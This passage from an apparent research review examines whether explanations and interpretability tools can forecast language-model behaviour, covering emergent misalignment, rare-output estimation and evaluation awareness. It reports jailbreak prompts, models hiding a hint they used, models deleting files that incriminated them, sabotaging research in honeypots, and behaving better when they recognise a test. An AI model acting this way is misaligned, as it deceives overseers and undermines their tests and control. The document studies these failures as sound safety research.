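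People who saw the two-feature formula were also no better at deciding when to rely on the model. After seeing each estimate, participants gave their own opinion of the price. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature version as a black box, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's estimates.

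The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was much too high because it counted bathrooms but not bedrooms. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and so gave them enough information to spot the mistake. They corrected the estimate less than participants who did not see the formula. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

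The researchers suspect that people busy with the formula had too much information to take in and so didn't notice the strange apartment. Predicting a model's output is therefore different from noticing that the output will be wrong, and designers who want to avoid surprises need both.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more acceptable

Many earlier studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0%.

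An explanation can improve results in that situation without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose it makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. In 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right 87 times, people would get 8.7 more cases right and 1.3 more wrong, so their accuracy would rise by 7.4 points.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews and answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the answer. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing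 just the answer and confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Similarly, if an explainer's report makes every account of the model more believable, including the false ones, a designer who reads it may not get any better at predicting what the model will do.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

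The classifiers in these experiments were small and their explanations were lists of words or numbers, but language models can explain themselves in sentences. An early experiment by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the experiment measured the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation but not without it, so it can't show how much the explanation helped.

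It also included questions that tested the wrong thing. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The predictor then has to guess whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfect explanation of the first answer wouldn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

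Mayne and colleagues addressed both problems. They took real records from seven collections, covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. They paired each record with another real record that differed in one or two details, giving 7,000 pairs. The subject models were 18 language models, including the leading ones of late 2025. Five language models, four of them also subject models, served as predictors. Each predictor received the first question, the subject model's answer and the second question, and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation.

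Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. Without them, the predictors were right between 64% and 75% of the time, depending on the subject model. Explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. If a predictor stated these accuracies as its confidence, its average surprise would fall from 0.85 to 0.68 bits per question.

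This is the best evidence for the third premise so far, but the size of the gain depended heavily on who was predicting:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate without explanations as the three weaker predictors were with them. This suggests that using a stronger predictor can improve accuracy as much as adding explanations, though the comparison is not exact because the two stronger predictors answered a smaller sample of the questions.

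Part of the gain came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the subject model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Telling the predictors how often answers usually change might have had some of the same effect, without explaining any particular decision.

### Does the model know something about itself?

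Another experiment by Mayne and colleagues bears on whether the explainer should be a separate tool. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. If a model's explanations contain real self-knowledge, they should improve predictions of its behavior more than the replacements do.

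The model's own explanation improved predictions slightly more than the substitute did. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with the substitute. Across five families, the substitute gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own explanation. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible reason for the answer, perhaps because capable models tend to weigh the same facts in similar ways. The remainder is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

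The explanations were also far from complete. A model sometimes answers the same question differently on different runs, which limits how well anyone can predict it. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises tests of explanations for often ignoring this. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by asking the questions many times. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's usual answers perfectly would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of what the explanations failed to convey was therefore predictable in principle.

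For the Qwen models, explanations written for users (135 words on average) helped predictors more than the full chain of thought (722 words on average). The relevant reason may be in the chain of thought but hard to find among many others.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For each of the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would carry on again.

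Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the normalised gain averaged 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. For some smaller models, explanations of moral choices made predictions significantly worse. These models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

### Could examples of past behaviour do the same job?

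Designers can predict a model's behaviour with little effort by looking at what it did before. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students had already seen 16 examples of the network's behaviour, so the test measures what explanations add to that knowledge. None of the five kinds of explanation produced a significant gain on this test.

In the apartment experiments, everyone with a model first saw ten examples of its estimates. People who could see the eight-feature formula then predicted the model's estimates less accurately, on average, than people in the other three groups, two of which had no formula. Complete information about a model can be less useful than a few examples if people can't do the calculation in their heads.

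Mayne and colleagues gave their predictors only one previous answer from the model. A company usually has thousands, so explanations would probably improve its predictions less than they did in the experiment. A few past answers might be enough to predict the smallest subject model, Qwen3-0.6B, because it chose the same answer to almost every question in a set.

Explanations can help people predict a model's behaviour when conditions change and its past behaviour becomes a poor guide. Weld and Bansal describe a readable model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia with high accuracy on its test data. Doctors who looked at it found that a history of asthma *lowered* the predicted risk, probably because the asthma patients in the data had already been receiving prompt, aggressive treatment. The model would therefore probably underestimate the danger to an asthma patient who had not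 been treated. More examples from the same hospitals would have confirmed that the model was accurate, but the explanation let doctors foresee a failure that hadn't happened yet.

Experiments with people had similar results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked participants to write down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about whether all pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the new question was nearly the same as the old one, because participants could guess without them that the answer would stay the same. They also didn't help when the new question changed a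 condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned.

An explanation is most likely to help someone predict a model's behaviour better than they could from its past behaviour alone when it identifies the factor that is about to change. Designers can't always ensure that it does, since they may not know what will change.

### Training an explainer to predict

Most explainers learn to describe a model, and researchers check afterwards whether the descriptions help with prediction. Transluce made prediction part of the training for its *predictive concept decoder*, built for Llama-3.1-8B (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Concept Decoders*). The tool's *encoder* turns Llama's activations into a short list of concepts, and its *decoder*, which starts as a copy of Llama, uses the list to answer questions.

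1. *Compress.* For each token, the encoder scores 32,768 possible concepts and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores.
2. *Learn to predict.* The researchers cut a passage from the web into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The subject model reads the first two, the encoder receives the activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. Both parts learn from the decoder's mistakes.
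3. *Learn to answer.* The researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

In symbols, the first step turns an activation *h* into

h′ = M · TopK(E · h + c)

where *E*, *c* and *M* are numbers learned in training and TopK sets all but the 16 largest scores to zero. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer. A person can also look up the concepts behind any answer, which isn't possible with an ordinary activation oracle.

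One test comes close to measuring whether explanations can predict a model's behavior. Huang and colleagues collected prompts that tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, for instance by presenting them as part of a dream. They gave the decoder activations from the prompt alone, before Llama's reply, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. For the dream prompts, the decoder identified the harmful action about half the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%. But the researchers had kept only prompts that worked, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on harmless ones.

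In another test, they asked Llama for a very large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely than Llama to reveal the hint.

Limiting the decoder to 16 concepts gives people a short, readable list to check. Removing the limit loses that list, but it more than tripled the decoder's success on one kind of trick prompt, and the version without the limit was also the best at revealing hints.

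Checking the list can also be less reliable than it seems. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also mentioned full stops, so the concept might have been active because of punctuation.

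A second example is more convincing. Llama often claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers. Concepts related to dates were active in more than 90% of these cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons for dates. Designers can use that explanation to make a testable prediction that Llama will make the mistake more often with 9.11, which looks like a date, than with 9.47, which doesn't.

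Huang and colleagues compared their decoder with other explainers and with questioning the subject model, and showed that it detects things those methods miss. This comparison doesn't measure a simulatability gain. To measure that, someone would have to forecast Llama's replies from the prompts alone and then again with the decoder's answers. The training in step 2 doesn't measure it either, because the decoder was predicting text from the web, not Llama's own replies.

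### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

All the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, but designers also read explanations themselves. Hong and Roth tested both language models and people as predictors, using the same kind of question. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, and collected its explanations. Then 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of the questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

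With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more right answers in 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The scale doesn't translate directly into probabilities, but suppose that 1 meant 50% sure, 5 meant certain, and the steps between them were equal. Average confidence would then have risen from 78% to 92%. If people had given those averages for every question, their average surprise would have risen from about 1.1 bits to 1.4 bits, even though they were right slightly more often. Someone who said 50% every time would have averaged exactly 1 bit. Real participants may have been more confident on the questions they got right, which would lower both figures, but the calculation shows how an explanation can leave people more surprised.

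A persuasive detail in an explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct prediction. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant who had correctly predicted GPT-4's answer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and switched to a wrong prediction.

In the same study, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to predict if they judged that they had too little information, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Testing a tool only on language models may therefore mislead its makers about how much it will help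 human designers.

### When explanations reduced over-reliance

Explanations don't always make people more credulous. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues compared highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer with highlighting the words for both answers. People who saw both were less inclined to accept wrong advice, probably because they were less likely to stop after a positive first sentence and miss a complaint at the end. But people performed better overall when only one side was highlighted. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. This seemed to move people's trust in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their decisions.

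Hong and Roth found a similar effect in language models. Without an explanation, the models often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations made them less likely to assume this, especially when the first answer was wrong. In those cases, they predicted a repeat 20 to 30 percentage points less often on altered questions written by language models. Their predictions also became more accurate, which was not guaranteed, since predicting a new answer helps only when GPT-4 gives one.

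The apartment experiments suggest that whether people make their own estimate before seeing the model matters as much as the explanation. In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to estimate every price before introducing the model. Participants who then saw the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than those in the earlier experiments. They may have noticed the odd apartment while making their own estimates. Designers could likewise write down their own forecast before reading an explainer's report, which would also give them a baseline for measuring whether the report helped.

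In a fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment's combination of rooms was unusual. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Such a warning is easy to write for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which anyone can see is odd, but much harder to write for a language model, because nobody has a list of the inputs on which it will behave strangely.

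## Can the tools warn of behaviour that is rare or has not yet appeared?

Without a list of the inputs that make a model behave strangely, designers usually run as many tests as they can and hope to find some of those inputs. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and at that rate a billion uses would produce a million failures. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure, and even then the limit would hold only if real users sent the same kinds of request as the testers.

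### Extrapolating from near misses

If testers ask a dangerous question once, a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look the same as one that always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured how close each query came to succeeding. Their method has four steps:

1. *Measure.* For each query in a small test, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers, or read off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
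2. *Select.* Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. *Fit.* Turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. *Extend.* Follow the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

Suppose the worst query in every 100 has a 0.1% chance of success, and the worst in every 1,000 has a 1% chance. Written as 10⁻ᵏ, these probabilities have k = 3 and k = 2, so *k* has shrunk by a third. Extending the line assumes that *k* shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have k = 1.33, or a 4.6% chance of success, and the worst in 100,000 would have k = 0.89, or 13%. The method can therefore use a test in which no query had more than a 1% chance of success to predict a query that works about one time in eight.

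Jones and colleagues mostly tested this method on Claude models that are now old. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. They also forecast how often a company's general instructions to a model would lead it to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

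| What they forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the worst query gets the harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in total (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

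In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large often made little absolute difference. Underestimates are the errors that lead designers to release something dangerous, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

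These were real forecasts in that the method never saw the larger set. But the researchers had named the behaviour in advance, so the method could reduce surprise only about how often it would happen. It also does not explain why a query works. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their queries in response to the model.

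### Estimating a rare output from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to calculate the probability of rare behaviour from the network itself. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example in which a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once. Each condition has a one in a million chance, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples, but waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

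ARC doesn't expect anyone to read the explanation behind such an estimate. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, but an algorithm would calculate the estimate from it. If this worked, designers could foresee a behaviour without understanding it.

The experiments so far are very small. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used language models with one, two or four layers. The input was a random string of tokens, and the rare event was that the model ranked one chosen token first. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method got only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never see the event. They tried two main approaches:

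- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the token, draws samples from a distribution that favours those inputs, and corrects for the bias. If an input is 10,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, each hit on it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit.
- *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to what the network computes. In its best version, a program splits each of the 65,536 final activations into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations without running the model again, and the share that would produce the token is the estimate.

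Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It isn't feasible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of any code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password could present the same difficulty.

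Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. Pairing up parts of activations tends to overestimate the probability, because the parts are uncorrelated but not independent. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which designers of a real system wouldn't have.

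Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If one in ten activations is kept in each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method did better than pairing in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, pairing could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A designer who can't tolerate a missed danger might therefore prefer pairing even where it is less accurate.

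Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, began with a mathematical description of random inputs (their average, spread and how the numbers vary together) and calculated how each layer would change it, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, and their error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695.

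These networks had random weights, however, so they had learned nothing. The most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents the result as an early step, part of the "base case" for a method that would work on any trained network. Wu and colleagues think that applying the method to trained networks will probably require access to their training history. Nobody can yet use this approach to estimate how often a chatbot will do something dangerous.

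### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

All these methods need somebody to name the event first, and with *emergent misalignment* the difficulty was thinking of the event at all. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* well-behaved models (trained them a little further) on code with security flaws, written in answer to programming requests. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

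The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented insecure code as educational. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect with wrong advice on other subjects. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

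*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the result as unexpected. This suggests that researchers had given it a low probability, but the description isn't a forecast that anyone can score in bits. As its title indicates, OpenAI's paper attributes the effect to features for a *persona*, a character that the model can adopt. The researchers found this explanation after the misbehaviour was known, so it could help only with later cases.

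Those later cases vary more than the first reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, so a warning that all 12 would show it would have been wrong for ten. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, but other training data can produce it in much smaller models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate depends on the data, the model and the training set-up. Two models with the same overall rate can also have quite different faults.

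Ordinary tests may also miss the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide it until the context resembles the training data. When GPT-4o models had been trained on a mix that included insecure code, adding a code template to an everyday question made misaligned answers more common. Designers who apply a remedy and then see good answers to everyday questions may have removed the effect only in the situations they tested.

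### Forecasts made from the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict such effects before training. Their forecaster receives a description of a model, a training dataset and a named fault, such as sycophancy or deception. It estimates the probability that training on that dataset will increase the fault clearly more than harmless training does. The researchers measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer.

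The forecaster works in three stages:

1. *Read the data.* An agent built on GPT-5 searches the 1,000 training examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns.
2. *Score it.* A language model reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each of 16 faults. The highest of these scores serves as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts.
3. *Combine.* A simple formula produces the probability:

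p = sigmoid(a·S + b·B + c·R + d·T + e)

Here *S* is the score for a given fault, *B* is the highest score for any fault, *R* is how often that given fault emerged in earlier training runs, and *T* is how often the model chose the misaligned answers before training. The program learns the other numbers from weaker models.

The formula relies almost entirely on *B*. Chen and colleagues included it because earlier work had traced emergent misalignment to a broadly misaligned persona rather than to a match between the subject of the training data and the subject of the question. That explanation came only after emergent misalignment had been discovered, but it became part of a tool for forecasting new cases. The reliance on *B* also suggests that the tool is better at recognising a corrupting dataset than at predicting which faults the dataset will cause.

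The test used 426 combinations of model, dataset and fault. It held back the five most capable models and a separate group of datasets, so both were new to the forecaster. On a version of the test in which the fault emerged in exactly half the cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Leading language models that were asked the question directly did no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Models did worse than chance at ranking the risks of their own training.

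The 69.7% is an average of the share of faults the forecaster caught and the share of harmless cases it correctly cleared. It therefore fixes only the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is about 39 percentage points. If the forecaster was equally good at both, its hit rate was 69.7% and its false-alarm rate 30.3%. Only about 22% of the original combinations led to a fault, so 1,000 of them would turn out like this:

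| | Fault emerged | Fault did not emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster gave a warning | 153 | 236 |
| Forecaster gave no warning | 67 | 544 |

About 39% of the warnings would be right, and 11% of the combinations without a warning would still develop the fault. Designers who knew only the 22% base rate would have an average surprise of 0.76 bits per combination, and these warnings would reduce it modestly, to 0.68 bits. The real improvement is probably somewhat larger, because the forecaster's exact probabilities contain more information than a yes or no, but it is still modest.

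The forecaster used only information available before training, but the researchers had already trained the models and chosen which faults to ask about. The test therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster could predict a fault missing from their list. Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, models trained on the rest usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers audited the models' conduct in conversations using Petri, the agent-based testing tool, these models did little better than those trained on all the data.

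A forecaster could also look inside the model before narrow fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) recorded a model's activations at this stage as it read the test questions, and found that they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Some of the variation in misbehaviour between questions therefore seems to reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. But a predictor has to learn this link from models that have already had the harmful training, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the effect the first time.

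### Comparing a model before and after training

After training, designers can still look for unwanted changes before they release the model. In *model diffing*, they run the same text through the versions from before and after training and subtract one set of activations from the other. What the two versions share should mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the training.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who used natural language autoencoders to describe such differences in words, also measured their size:

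shift = (squared distance between the old and new activations) / (typical squared spread between ordinary prompts)

A shift of 0 means that training left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means that training moved it about as far as ordinary prompts differ from one another. Measuring the shift takes little compute and shows where training had a large effect, but a harmless change of tone could produce a large shift as easily as a new goal could.

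The descriptions are meant to show which it is. The researchers tested them on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had developed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and advice about extreme sports. The descriptions detected the misalignment better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods of comparison.

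Reading the difference has an advantage over testing, because an auditor could find traces of what training changed without first thinking of the right question. In these models, later text can't affect the activations of earlier tokens, so the tokens before the user's message have the same activations in every conversation. The auditor could read those tokens, as the researchers did with the secret-word models. It is less clear whether this would expose a fault that depends on a trigger, because the change might affect the activations only after the trigger appears.

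*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers a clue about why narrow training has broad effects. It compared how fine-tuning shifted activations on prompts from the training data and on unrelated test questions, and found the two shifts moderately to highly similar. A large shift on unrelated questions could therefore be a warning even if the answers still look normal, although a designer would need to know how much harmless training shifts activations on the same questions.

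In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew that the retrained models had a fault. The method also depends on having an earlier version without the fault. If the fault was present before the training under study, it may cancel out along with everything else the two versions share.

### Signs that come before a sudden change

Designers may also be surprised by an ability that seems to appear all at once as training continues or models grow. Some of this suddenness can come from the way they measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong:

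| Reliability of each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model improves a lot but still fails almost every time. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see little improvement until the success rate rose sharply. A tool that tracked the steps inside the network could show the improvement much earlier. Barez and colleagues discuss such *internal precursors* in their survey, and list forecasting a model's behaviour as one of the safety uses of studying how it learns.

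The difficulty is knowing which internal steps to track. The surest way to find out is to analyse the workings of a model that already has the ability, which is too late to warn of its first appearance. The same measurements might still give warning in the next model, provided it learns the task in a similar way.

For emergent misalignment, the most practical early sign so far comes from a model's outputs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examined models at several points during fine-tuning and found that they mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance. The researchers already knew which fault to look for, so they were not forecasting a new one. But designers who save copies of a model during training can run the same tests on each copy and return to an earlier one if misaligned answers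 become more common.

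## What have the tools foreseen or missed in released systems?

Companies don't plant faults in the models they mean to sell, so auditors have no known right answer to check their findings against. Developers have used explainers on these models before release and published some of the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany a new model. The value of each finding depends on whether it came before the designers saw the behaviour, whether another method confirmed it, and whether it changed anyone's decision.

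Researchers usually notice a behaviour before they use the tools to explain it. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, Anthropic's interpretability team writes that it typically finds transcripts in which a model did something concerning, then looks for important features that were active in them. It can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. Explaining one incident may therefore give researchers warning of the next, but they have to discover the first by other means.

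One reason for working in this order is the amount of material. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives a separate set of features for every token, so if 100 features are active on each of 500 tokens, a single reply produces 50,000 feature activations. Many of them concern grammar or particular words. The same notes describe an attempt to reduce this number by averaging the model's activations over a whole reply before looking for features. When a small model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. But the averaged features were less useful for distinguishing between replies, because they left out specific phrases.

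### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, designers who rely on the test results will overestimate how well it will behave in real use.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 with 100 *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model never took a misaligned action in them, but described the situation as a test more than 80% of the time. Apollo Research tested the model independently and could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety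 tests* (2025).

Anyone who read the transcripts could see the awareness. What they could not see was how the model would behave without it, and more honeypots would not help if the model recognised those too. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the awareness inside the model:

1. *Find directions to suppress.* The researchers compared sparse autoencoder features at different points in training. Four that had become more active on the tests looked relevant, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". They added six related features. They also made four directions by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
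2. *Suppress them.* They ran the honeypots again, pushing the activations away from one of the 14 directions at every token.
3. *Compare with random features.* They did the same with ten features chosen at random, in case any disturbance of that size made the model misbehave.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made misaligned actions more common, with rates reaching 8% to 9% at most, but for most directions the rate was between zero and 5%. The random features had a smaller effect on awareness and produced no misaligned actions, so the rise can't be the result of just any disturbance. Suppressing these particular directions may still have damaged the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the altered model deleted the incriminating files without its usual discussion of whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledged damaged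 reasoning as a possible explanation.

Even the highest rate was below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots with nothing suppressed. On 50 prompts that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to sabotage research, suppression raised the number of misaligned actions from none to one or a few, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Suppression had no effect on misbehaviour in a test about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It added that this need not mean the model is scheming, since recognising a test might remind it of its principles.

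Although the researchers already knew about the awareness, this experiment comes close to a forecast because it estimates behaviour under conditions that the tests could not create. Suppose designers had trusted the clean honeypot results and given misbehaviour in a similar real situation a 1% chance. Raising that to 9% would reduce their surprise at such an event from 6.6 bits to 3.5, but add about 0.1 bits of surprise each time the model behaved well. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because checking would take many real situations in which a model could profit from misconduct.

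The same features were poor at predicting individual cases. Anthropic took ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model and left out those that mentioned a test. The activity of the four features on the prompt alone separated the good responses from the bad only slightly better than chance.

### Exaggerating what training changed

Anthropic also used a method that makes a new model's differences from an old one easier to see. The researchers replaced the new model's score for each possible next word with

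amplified score = new + α · (new − old)

where *new* and *old* are the two models' scores for the same word. If a word scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting α to 1 raises it to 3. A tendency that training has strengthened only a little can then appear often enough to notice.

When the researchers amplified the differences between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model called honeypots tests more often, and often earlier in the transcript. In one example it recognised a test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned. It was also blunter, sometimes beginning its answer to a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check". Anthropic had been training the model to flatter users less, and inferred that this training might lead to rudeness if taken too far.

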